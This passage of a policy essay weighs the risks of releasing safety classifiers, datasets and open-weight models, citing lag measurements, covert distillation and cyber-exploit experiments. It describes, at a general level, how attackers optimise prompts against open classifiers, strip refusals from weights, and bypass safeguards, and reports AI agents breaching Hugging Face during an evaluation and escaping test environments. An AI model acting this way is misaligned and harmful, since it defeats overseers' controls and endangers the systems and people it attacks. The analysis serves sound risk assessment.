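Attackers can also learn from a release how to get past a defence, even if it gives them no new ability to do damage. This is the main worry about open safety classifiers, which are models that check the requests another model receives and the answers it gives.

OpenAI published the weights of two classifiers in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Companies used to train a classifier on examples of forbidden content, then collect new examples and retrain it whenever their rules changed. OpenAI's classifiers instead read a written policy and apply it, so a company can change its rules by editing a document (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*). In the same week as Antares, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks images as well as text.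 Mistral claims that it performs as well as models seven times its size (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

OpenAI's classifiers probably did little to spread capability in the ordinary sense, because recognising harmful content doesn't help much in producing it, and OpenAI had made the classifiers from general models it had already released. They do save small companies the cost of building a filter.

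An attacker trying to get past a closed classifier must send every attempt to the company that runs it, and the company may notice and close the account. An attacker who has the weights can work in private, using software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts, including strings that look like nonsense to a person, until one gets through. The attacker can then use that prompt on a real service. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that publication would make it easier to bypass both these classifiers and similar safeguards. Similar safeguards could be affected because attacks developed on open models sometimes also work on closed ones.

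Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative still thought the release was useful. He argued that determined attackers will succeed regardless, and said his group had stumbled on a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. An open classifier, however, can still stop less determined people. His argument is good for experts, because a closed classifier barely slows them. It is weaker for everyone else, because an expert can test prompts against an open classifier on his own computer and post a working one for people who would never have found it.

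Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some harm at first and stronger defences later, since researchers can study the weights too. Those stronger defences depend on companies replacing the old version when researchers find a weakness. OpenAI can fix the classifiers it runs itself but not the copies on other people's machines.

These experts spoke about a week after the release and had no measurements of attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard. Measuring how often prompts that beat the public copy also beat a company's live system would settle the matter. The company writes its own policy and can keep it secret, so an attacker practises on an approximation of the live system. Publishing the weights adds little risk if most successful prompts fail when the policy changes, but if most still work, every company that adopts the same classifier shares its weaknesses.

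### Anthropic's preference data

The clearest case of a safety release that spread a general ability is the dataset of about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic published in April 2022, from its work on training an assistant with human feedback. Each comparison contains a conversation, two possible replies, and a label for the better one, meaning the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful reply in others. Anthropic intended the data for training the model that predicts people's ratings, and warned that fine-tuning a chatbot directly on the conversations could make it harmful.

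Other developers soon used the data to build chatbots. CarperAI, a laboratory EleutherAI set up to work on human feedback, combined it with two other public collections to train the rating model for StableVicuna, an open chatbot that Stability AI released in April 2023. MosaicML, a company that sold tools for training models, fine-tuned its open model MPT-7B-Instruct directly on a filtered selection of the conversations, despite the warning.

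Meta was the largest developer to use it. Meta began training the rating models for Llama 2, whose weights it released in July 2023, on public comparisons, including Anthropic's, while it collected its own. It eventually had about 1.4 million of its own but kept the public ones in the mixture because they did no harm and might help the rating models handle unfamiliar conversations.

Models trained on the data learned to be good assistants, which is a general and commercially valuable skill. The data saved some recipients more time than others. Meta could pay for ratings, so it gained at most an earlier start. StableVicuna's developers had far less money and would have found human comparisons harder to replace. By 2023, however, a small developer could get much of the same behaviour by training a model to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Alpaca had already been trained this way on answers from an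 earlier OpenAI model.

The release also helped make Llama 2 safer. Meta used Anthropic's comparisons of harmful and harmless replies to build the rating model used to train Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests. The downloadable chat version included those refusals, but anyone able to fine-tune it could remove them and keep the model's helpfulness.

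## Who catches up, and how soon would they have done so anyway?

Meta and the developers of StableVicuna downloaded the same comparisons from Anthropic, but only Meta could easily have paid for a replacement. How much time a release saves a recipient depends on what the recipient lacks and what alternatives it has. The flaw-finding team can expect roughly four kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | What usually holds them back | Artifacts most likely to help | What they can use instead |
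|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories a few months behind | Chips, hard training tasks with reliable scoring | Checker, tasks, new training methods | Their own models, covert distillation |
| Small companies and academics | Computing power, specialised data | Dataset, recipe, weights | Larger open-weight models |
| Individuals | Hardware, skill | Distilled model, easy-to-use tools | Cheap online services |
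| Criminals | Skill, organisation, a way into victims' networks | Easy-to-use tools, weights they can run in private | Larger open-weight models with the safeguards removed |

A laboratory such as Z.ai or Moonshot has little use for the team's weights, because it already has much stronger models. It is more likely to be short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that the US government tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai reportedly postponed releases as a result. A dataset can't replace chips, but good tasks help a laboratory get more out of the chips it has. Z.ai would probably be more interested in the team's checker than in its model.

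Small companies and universities can get a strong base model for free. The newsletter Technically reports that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion by March 2026, and that 70% of developers who make new models from existing ones start from Qwen. Small companies and universities are more likely to lack specialised data and money for experiments, so they would save the most from having the 40,000 examples and the recipe.

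Individuals often can't run a large model at home, but they can pay to use one online. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, public information about a recent flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model combined the two into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Professionals supplied that attention, though, and a beginner might not have known what to ask for or how to tell whether the result worked.

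Criminals need more than a capable model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing a potential attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The team's model could make up for some missing skill and knowledge, but it wouldn't provide other things an attacker needs, such as a way to launder ransom payments. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal world, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If he is right, a general agent would be much more useful to a criminal than a model that only lists suspicious files.

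Money is becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A small gang could afford that, though one of its members would need to know how to set up the work.

### How long is the wait?

Nobody has directly measured how far criminals or universities lag behind the frontier. The usual substitute is the lag of the best open-weight model, since anyone with the hardware can run it.

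The most detailed measurement for security skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually need someone with over ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

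AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the model starts inside a company's network of about 20 machines and has to carry out a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model even when it was new.

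AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $100 could make one attempt with Opus or 84 with V4-Pro, although the extra attempts would not help if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

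AISI trusts its results on networks less than its results on short tasks because it has only a few networks. When a model stalls on a network, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a security skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so real companies should be harder to attack. But AISI didn't adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

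The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Axios had been more favourable in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), reporting that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in part of Chrome into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

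These figures soon went out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the two institutes tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. But it did not build an exploit that gave an attacker full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

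Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about a month later. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, an open model had caught up in under five months with one of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. But the institutes and Anthropic clearly ran the benchmark differently, since Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, and the two models might not have scored so closely in the institutes' set-up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, which gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3.

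The lag in general ability is somewhat shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in their organisation's previous analysis. The newest figure is 64 days, from Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He counts the days between an open model's release and the first day any publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index made for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach.

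By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Measured this way, a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it is shortest on release day. Dborin's *Prediction* had forecast an open model at the frontier for the same day as Raschka's measurement.

| Measurement | Open model | What it covers | Lag |
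|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models of early 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 3 months |

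All of these estimates may be too short, because developers sometimes train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model came within 1.4 percentage points of the best score on a public mathematics test, but on CAISI's private test of translating programs into another language it scored 41.7%, compared with 80.1% for Mythos Preview. The mathematics test exaggerates the contrast, because several models got almost full marks, which left little room for a gap.

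Familiar code causes a similar problem in security tests. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised during training contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it's unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter. The finding suggests that any of these models would do worse on private code.

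Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This limitation hardly matters for the flaw-finding team, because the people who might download its model can't use a laboratory's private models either.

### Developers with weaker safeguards

A developer's lag in capability doesn't show what it will do with a capable model once it has one. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The Next Web reports that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability but refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Z.ai had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2.

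CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, even when CAISI added a published trick for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated motive. SaferAI's finding may therefore depend on how it worded its tasks. That would not be very reassuring, since a criminal can also leave out the motive.

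Z.ai was more careful with its next model. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, Axios reports. Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. But when Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios, the model refused none and completed three. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got round its safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

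Better training would help only up to a point. Z.ai can screen and monitor use of its own service, but it can't do so when somebody runs the weights elsewhere. Refusals are part of the weights, but Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its ordinary ability. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open weights, cites a team that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

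The flaw-finding team can therefore end up helping criminals by helping a laboratory. If Z.ai trains its next model on the team's published tasks, using chips that a criminal lacks, the criminal gets the result when Z.ai publishes the weights. A dataset that looks useless without a data centre can still reach people with a graphics card about one release later, as part of a much stronger model.

### Compared with what?

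GLM-5.3 also makes the team's own model look less dangerous. If criminals can already download something better, an additional flaw finder may change very little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison the basis of a test in 2024. By Zhang's account, their concept of marginal risk measures how far a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. If A is everything available to recipient i before the release, r is the release, and Rᵢ is the harm to expect from that recipient, then

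marginal risk = Rᵢ(A + r) − Rᵢ(A)

NTIA applied the idea to open weights in general, comparing them with closed models and free attack tools such as Metasploit. It concluded that the marginal cyber risk was uncertain and probably depended on the attacker's existing skill. It also pointed out that hackers may not bother to replace methods that already work.

Suppose the team publishes its 30-billion-weight model in December 2026. The release adds almost no risk from people who can run GLM-5.3, unless the team's narrow training has made its model better than GLM-5.3 at finding flaws. Someone with only a laptop can't run GLM-5.3, so for that person the comparison should be with online services.

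Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test by the Israeli company A Security. The company built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave every model the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws per run at $0.81 per confirmed finding. The closed models found 86% at best and cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per finding. The prices leave out several parts of the system, and A Security tested none of Anthropic's models, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek is ahead of the frontier. But it does mean that someone with $20 and an internet connection has a strong alternative to the team's model.

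Running the model on a laptop would still give the user some privacy. A maintainer with confidential code might want this, but it is probably worth more to a thief. A thief with a little money, however, can rent a server and run a larger open model there. Releasing the weights therefore seems to add a small marginal risk, mostly from people who want to hide what they do and have a laptop but can't afford to rent a server.

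GLM-5.3 is a substitute for the team's weights, but not for its 40,000 examples or its checker. It makes the examples more useful, because a developer who fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on them may get a better flaw finder than either GLM-5.3 or the team's model. As open models get stronger, releasing a small model adds less risk, but releasing good training material can add more. Checking whether a stronger model exists is therefore not enough to assess the risk of releasing a dataset.

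The test also needs an agreed baseline, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish. One analyst might compare the team's model with a search engine, another with GLM-5.3, and a third with whatever will be free in six months. For cyber skills, the search engine is now plainly the wrong choice. The choice between the other two depends on how long people would otherwise wait.

### "They would get it anyway"

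Suppose the team's model finds flaws as well as the best closed model did x months ago, and open models trail closed ones by L months. Without the release, people who rely on open models would wait about L − x more months for the same ability. If x is larger than L, they already have it.

How much time the release saves people depends on which measured lag is right. If the team's model is as good as the best closed model of two months ago, the release saves one month at Raschka's lag of three months, five months at a lag of seven, and eight months at the lag of ten that private benchmarks suggest. People would get the capability anyway in all three cases, but that is a much better defence of the release if the lag is three months.

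For most small projects, x is probably larger than L, at least for common skills. The team starts from an open base model that is already months behind the frontier, then works for a year. During that year, Z.ai and Moonshot release several new models. Unless fine-tuning improves the old base model a lot, people who follow open models already have something better by the time the team publishes.

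A neglected skill could be an exception. AISI warns that its lag estimate applies only to cyber tasks, and even among those an average can hide wide differences. If the team had spent its year on software for a rare type of factory controller, there might be no other dataset covering that software and no company planning to make one. L could then be years, and nobody would have measured it.

The reply also assumes that people can switch to another supplier without losing much. In June 2026 Washington blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the opening this gave Chinese competitors. Users who had lost the best model could get another at once, but a weaker one, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with a model from the previous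 December. Holding back an artifact often means that people get a weaker substitute and wait some months longer for one as good.

### Covert distillation

Laboratories behind the frontier can get training data without relying on open releases. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly training on Claude's answers. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

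Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it from resellers. A reseller runs a large network of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and mixes a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers, which makes the laboratory's requests harder to spot. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it.

MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Even DeepSeek's campaign collected about two and a half times as many answers as the s1 team did. Among other things, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides a score for training by trial and error. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

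The data was cheap for what it was. If each of MiniMax's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of answers at $15 per million, the whole collection would have cost $390,000. That is about 0.3% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing over four quarters. (Resellers may charge more or less than this.)

It's much harder to determine how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress these campaigns explain. Anthropic says that this rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and if distillation explains the progress, that progress doesn't show that the limits have failed. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions against all three companies, but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure what a campaign contributed. It also lists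 other ways Chinese laboratories have kept up, including smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their gains, according to Tom's Hardware.

The evidence on how much distillation helps developers catch up is mixed. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests the data was valuable to it. But Anthropic's February post doesn't mention Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 became the strongest open model at cyber tasks six months later. Z.ai attributes that model's gains to practice in its own training environments, though it may still have used distillation, which can help build such environments.

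A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to about nine months. A longer lag would make distillation look more important, but the US tightened its rules on rented chips around the same time, so either change could explain it.

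Even a cautious reading of this evidence is useful to the flaw-finding team. A laboratory that can collect 13 million exchanges doesn't need the 40,000 explanations the team got from its commercial teacher. It may want the tested repairs and the checker, because those required running real programs. The explanations are more useful to a university that can't collect exchanges this way because it obeys a company's terms of service, or to a beginner who couldn't set up a distillation campaign, whether his intentions are good or bad.

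### Can a small push last?

Even if a release speeds something up, the effect may fade. Forethought acknowledges in its appendices that market forces or better technology might outweigh a small project's effect, and that work tied to one generation of AI can become irrelevant, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived.

Forethought thinks a push can still have value, because the market might take a year or two to adjust. A short acceleration can matter a great deal at a crucial time, and it can last if early progress leads to more. Forethought expects curated datasets to keep their value better than software written around a particular model.

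The team's model weights would probably be out of date within months, given that Moonshot and Z.ai released three strong models between July and November 2026. The team's dataset of 40,000 examples would keep improving new base models for as long as software contained the same kinds of flaw. Releasing the dataset is therefore a greater concern than releasing the model if the team is worried about speeding up the wrong people.

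Attackers have a crucial advantage when they get a capability before defenders have repaired the flaws it can exploit. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, or at least 2,000 a month on average. If a release had given attackers a similar model two months earlier, it might have exposed thousands of flaws that nobody had found yet. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, so these numbers overstate the benefit of those months.

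A two-month acceleration in a quiet period, with a weaker model, would do much less. If a group of criminals causes $1 million of damage a month with some capability, giving it to them two months early adds roughly $2 million of damage. If they are too disorganised to use the capability, a possibility that Zhang's attributes allow for, early access adds no damage.

### Many small releases

The obvious objection to judging releases one at a time is that each release can pass the test even when their combined effect is large. This can happen in two ways, which call for different answers.

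Sometimes the releases build on one another. If twelve projects in a year each publish a tool that brings the same criminal capability forward by a week, together they bring it forward by twelve weeks. The marginal-risk test still works here as long as each project records its week. Rounding the week down to zero because it's small is a mistake, much like rounding down a small budget in the budget-share argument.

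The marginal-risk test works less well when releases duplicate one another. Suppose ten teams plan to publish equally good flaw-finding tools in the same month, and criminals would otherwise get such a tool six months later. Each team's release makes no difference, because the other nine will publish anyway. All ten releases therefore pass the test, even though together they give criminals the tool six months early.

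The cheap reasoning models of early 2025, such as Sky-T1 and s1-32B, nearly fit this pattern. Almost none made a difference on its own, but together they made it widely known that a small set of worked answers could produce a reasoning model.

One way to deal with duplicates is to divide the effect equally, which gives each of the ten teams 0.6 months, or about 18 days. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help a single team decide whether to publish when it can't influence the others. If the others will publish anyway, holding back its own release won't delay anyone. The team should be fairly sure of this rather than assume it, because the other nine may be making the same assumption about it.

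A foundation that funds all ten projects, however, is responsible for the whole six months, even if each applicant correctly reports a marginal risk of zero. The same is true of any other party that can influence all ten, such as a website that hosts all the files or a government that sets one rule for all of them.

The baseline also moves. In 2024 NTIA compared open models with search engines and Metasploit, and in December 2026 the natural comparison is GLM-5.3. A flaw finder that would have looked alarming in 2024 looks harmless now because other developers have since released stronger models. A team deciding today is right to compare its tool with GLM-5.3, since nobody can take that model back. But if every developer reasons this way, the baseline rises with each release. The few that raise it furthest, such as Z.ai with GLM-5.3, can't justify their releases this way, because no stronger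 open model existed when they published.

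## Do defenders gain more than others from an open release?

Marginal risk covers only the harm a release adds. Defenders can download the same files as criminals, so a release that helps criminals may still leave people safer if defenders use it to prevent more harm than it causes. Supporters of open weights often assume that defenders will do so. A good example for their side came in July 2026, when an open-weight model helped a company investigate a break-in after closed models had refused to help. But three months later, researchers used another open model to turn software fixes into attacks.

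### When publication protects people

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. One factor is counterfactual possession, or whether each side would have had the knowledge anyway. Another is whether each side has the skill and resources to absorb and use it. Defenders also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk without enormous cost.

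These factors imply that publication helps attackers of moderate skill most. They can use a discovery they would not have made on their own, whereas a national intelligence agency may have made it already and a beginner may not be able to use it.

Whether publishing a flaw reduces attacks depends on how many users get the fix and how many criminal groups already knew about the flaw. In a simple model, the number of attacks is proportional to the number of groups that know about the flaw multiplied by the share of users who are still unprotected. If two groups know today, nobody is protected, and publication raises the number of groups to 20, attacks fall below their old level only once the fix has reached more than 90% of users. If ten groups already knew, the fix has to reach just over half of users.

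Software fixes can spread very fast. A developer may write a patch in an afternoon, and a browser such as Firefox downloads it in the background. Biological defences take much longer. A paper on making a virus more dangerous would help a capable attacker as soon as it came out, whereas defenders would need a vaccine or drug, then trials, factories and people willing to take it. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation.

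Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. Some AI tools work by deceiving people, for example by imitating a relative's voice on the telephone, and people's susceptibility to such deception can't be patched like a software flaw.

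It is harder to tell whether defenders gain more than others from a flaw-finding model. Maintainers can repair each flaw it finds, but no repair stops the model from finding the next one. Suppose a new tool lets maintainers and criminals find the same 100 flaws in a day, and the maintainers can repair ten a week. They would finish the last repair ten weeks later, and a better flaw finder would not help them finish sooner.

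Z.ai's search for flaws suggests that such backlogs are realistic. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company worked with Chinese security teams and found 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 open-source projects. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, only 53 of the flaws were public. Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects about others, and planned to publish the model's weights about two weeks after the announcement.

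### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the website where many developers publish open-weight models. In July 2026, AI agents got into part of its systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who used to test AI models' cyber skills at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that OpenAI's models had already escaped their test environment twice within the company.

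Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through warnings, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. They first tried closed models, but the analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

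The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, and finished in hours what would usually have taken them days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords and the attackers' data inside the company.

Hugging Face said it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack. The company's monitoring had detected the intruders, and its staff closed the hole, rebuilt machines and replaced the stolen keys. Commentators soon made larger claims about the incident. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, said that the model had defused the danger, and concluded that AI defence matches AI offence when safety filters don't get in the way. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it.

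The incident is still good evidence that defenders can gain from open weights, but it is less clear how much they gained from GLM-5.2, which had come out only the month before. Without it, Hugging Face could have tried an older open model, asked a closed provider to lift its filters, or spent days reading the log. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with an older model, so GLM-5.2 could have saved anything from a few minutes to several days.

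Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to use the release, since it employs AI engineers and owns suitable hardware. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for organisations without those resources. Another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. But a hospital would still need someone who knew how to set them up during a break-in.

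### Attacks built from repairs

A published repair can help attackers. Firefox's developers work in public, so a repair appears in the published code before users receive it in an update. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to try to work out what was wrong. The time between publication and the update is called the patch gap.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days for the Firefox fixes it studied. Anthropic chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. Large organisations often take many weeks or months to fix flaws in the software they use.

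*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 act as an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model could use only information that was public at the time. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

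GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, in one case within 12 hours. If an attack takes two days to build and users get the fix on day 19, they are exposed for 17 days. If every fix reached them within a week, they would be exposed for five days at most. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor updates, though a fix may miss the next update.

The advertised cost of about $1,000 per version leaves out large expenses, as does the $6 price of s1-32B. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, an average of nearly $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker would need to pay for some of that preparation once, and could then attack each new version for much less.

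Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and they all failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model.

The experiment also helped Firefox. The attacks on the newest versions needed an additional, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in the version released on 27 October. Mozilla could use GLM-5.3 in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show which side gains more from the model, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and then ship them faster. Mozilla can do both without restrictions on open models, but neither helps an organisation that takes months to install an update.

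### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026; Lichtenberg, 2026). The companies compared open weights with open-source software, which many people once distrusted and which now supports most of the internet. They accepted that open weights carry real risks but opposed a ban. They argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They added that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them, and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

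By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of them stood to gain from the policy they recommended. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Anthropic, which did not sign, makes its money from closed models.

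Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later. CBS News reports that he rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later produced some evidence for his view. They found that the simple techniques that usually got round GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, but accepted that it can help defenders too.

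Other closed models have done worse. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in models from xAI and Google. But those companies can update the only copies in use, while no developer can update weights that other people have downloaded. Hugging Face lists over 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models that someone has modified to stop them refusing requests.

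Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders can gain more than attackers, depending on who adopts AI fastest. He says that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. He thinks they also have more reason to change, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means. He notes that AI able to write deceptive messages has been available for years without transforming crime.

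Saxe argues for open weights on different grounds. He admits that stronger open models give more capability to attackers whom nobody can watch, and that attackers can remove the safeguards and train the models further. He accepts this because he thinks it would be much more dangerous for democracies to run their computer systems on Chinese models. That is a reason for a large American laboratory to publish a strong general model, but it has little to do with whether a six-person team should publish a tool that finds flaws.

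He also expects restrictions to fail. Open models were only a few months behind closed ones when he wrote, which fits AISI's later estimate for cyber skills. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries, and takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious actors.

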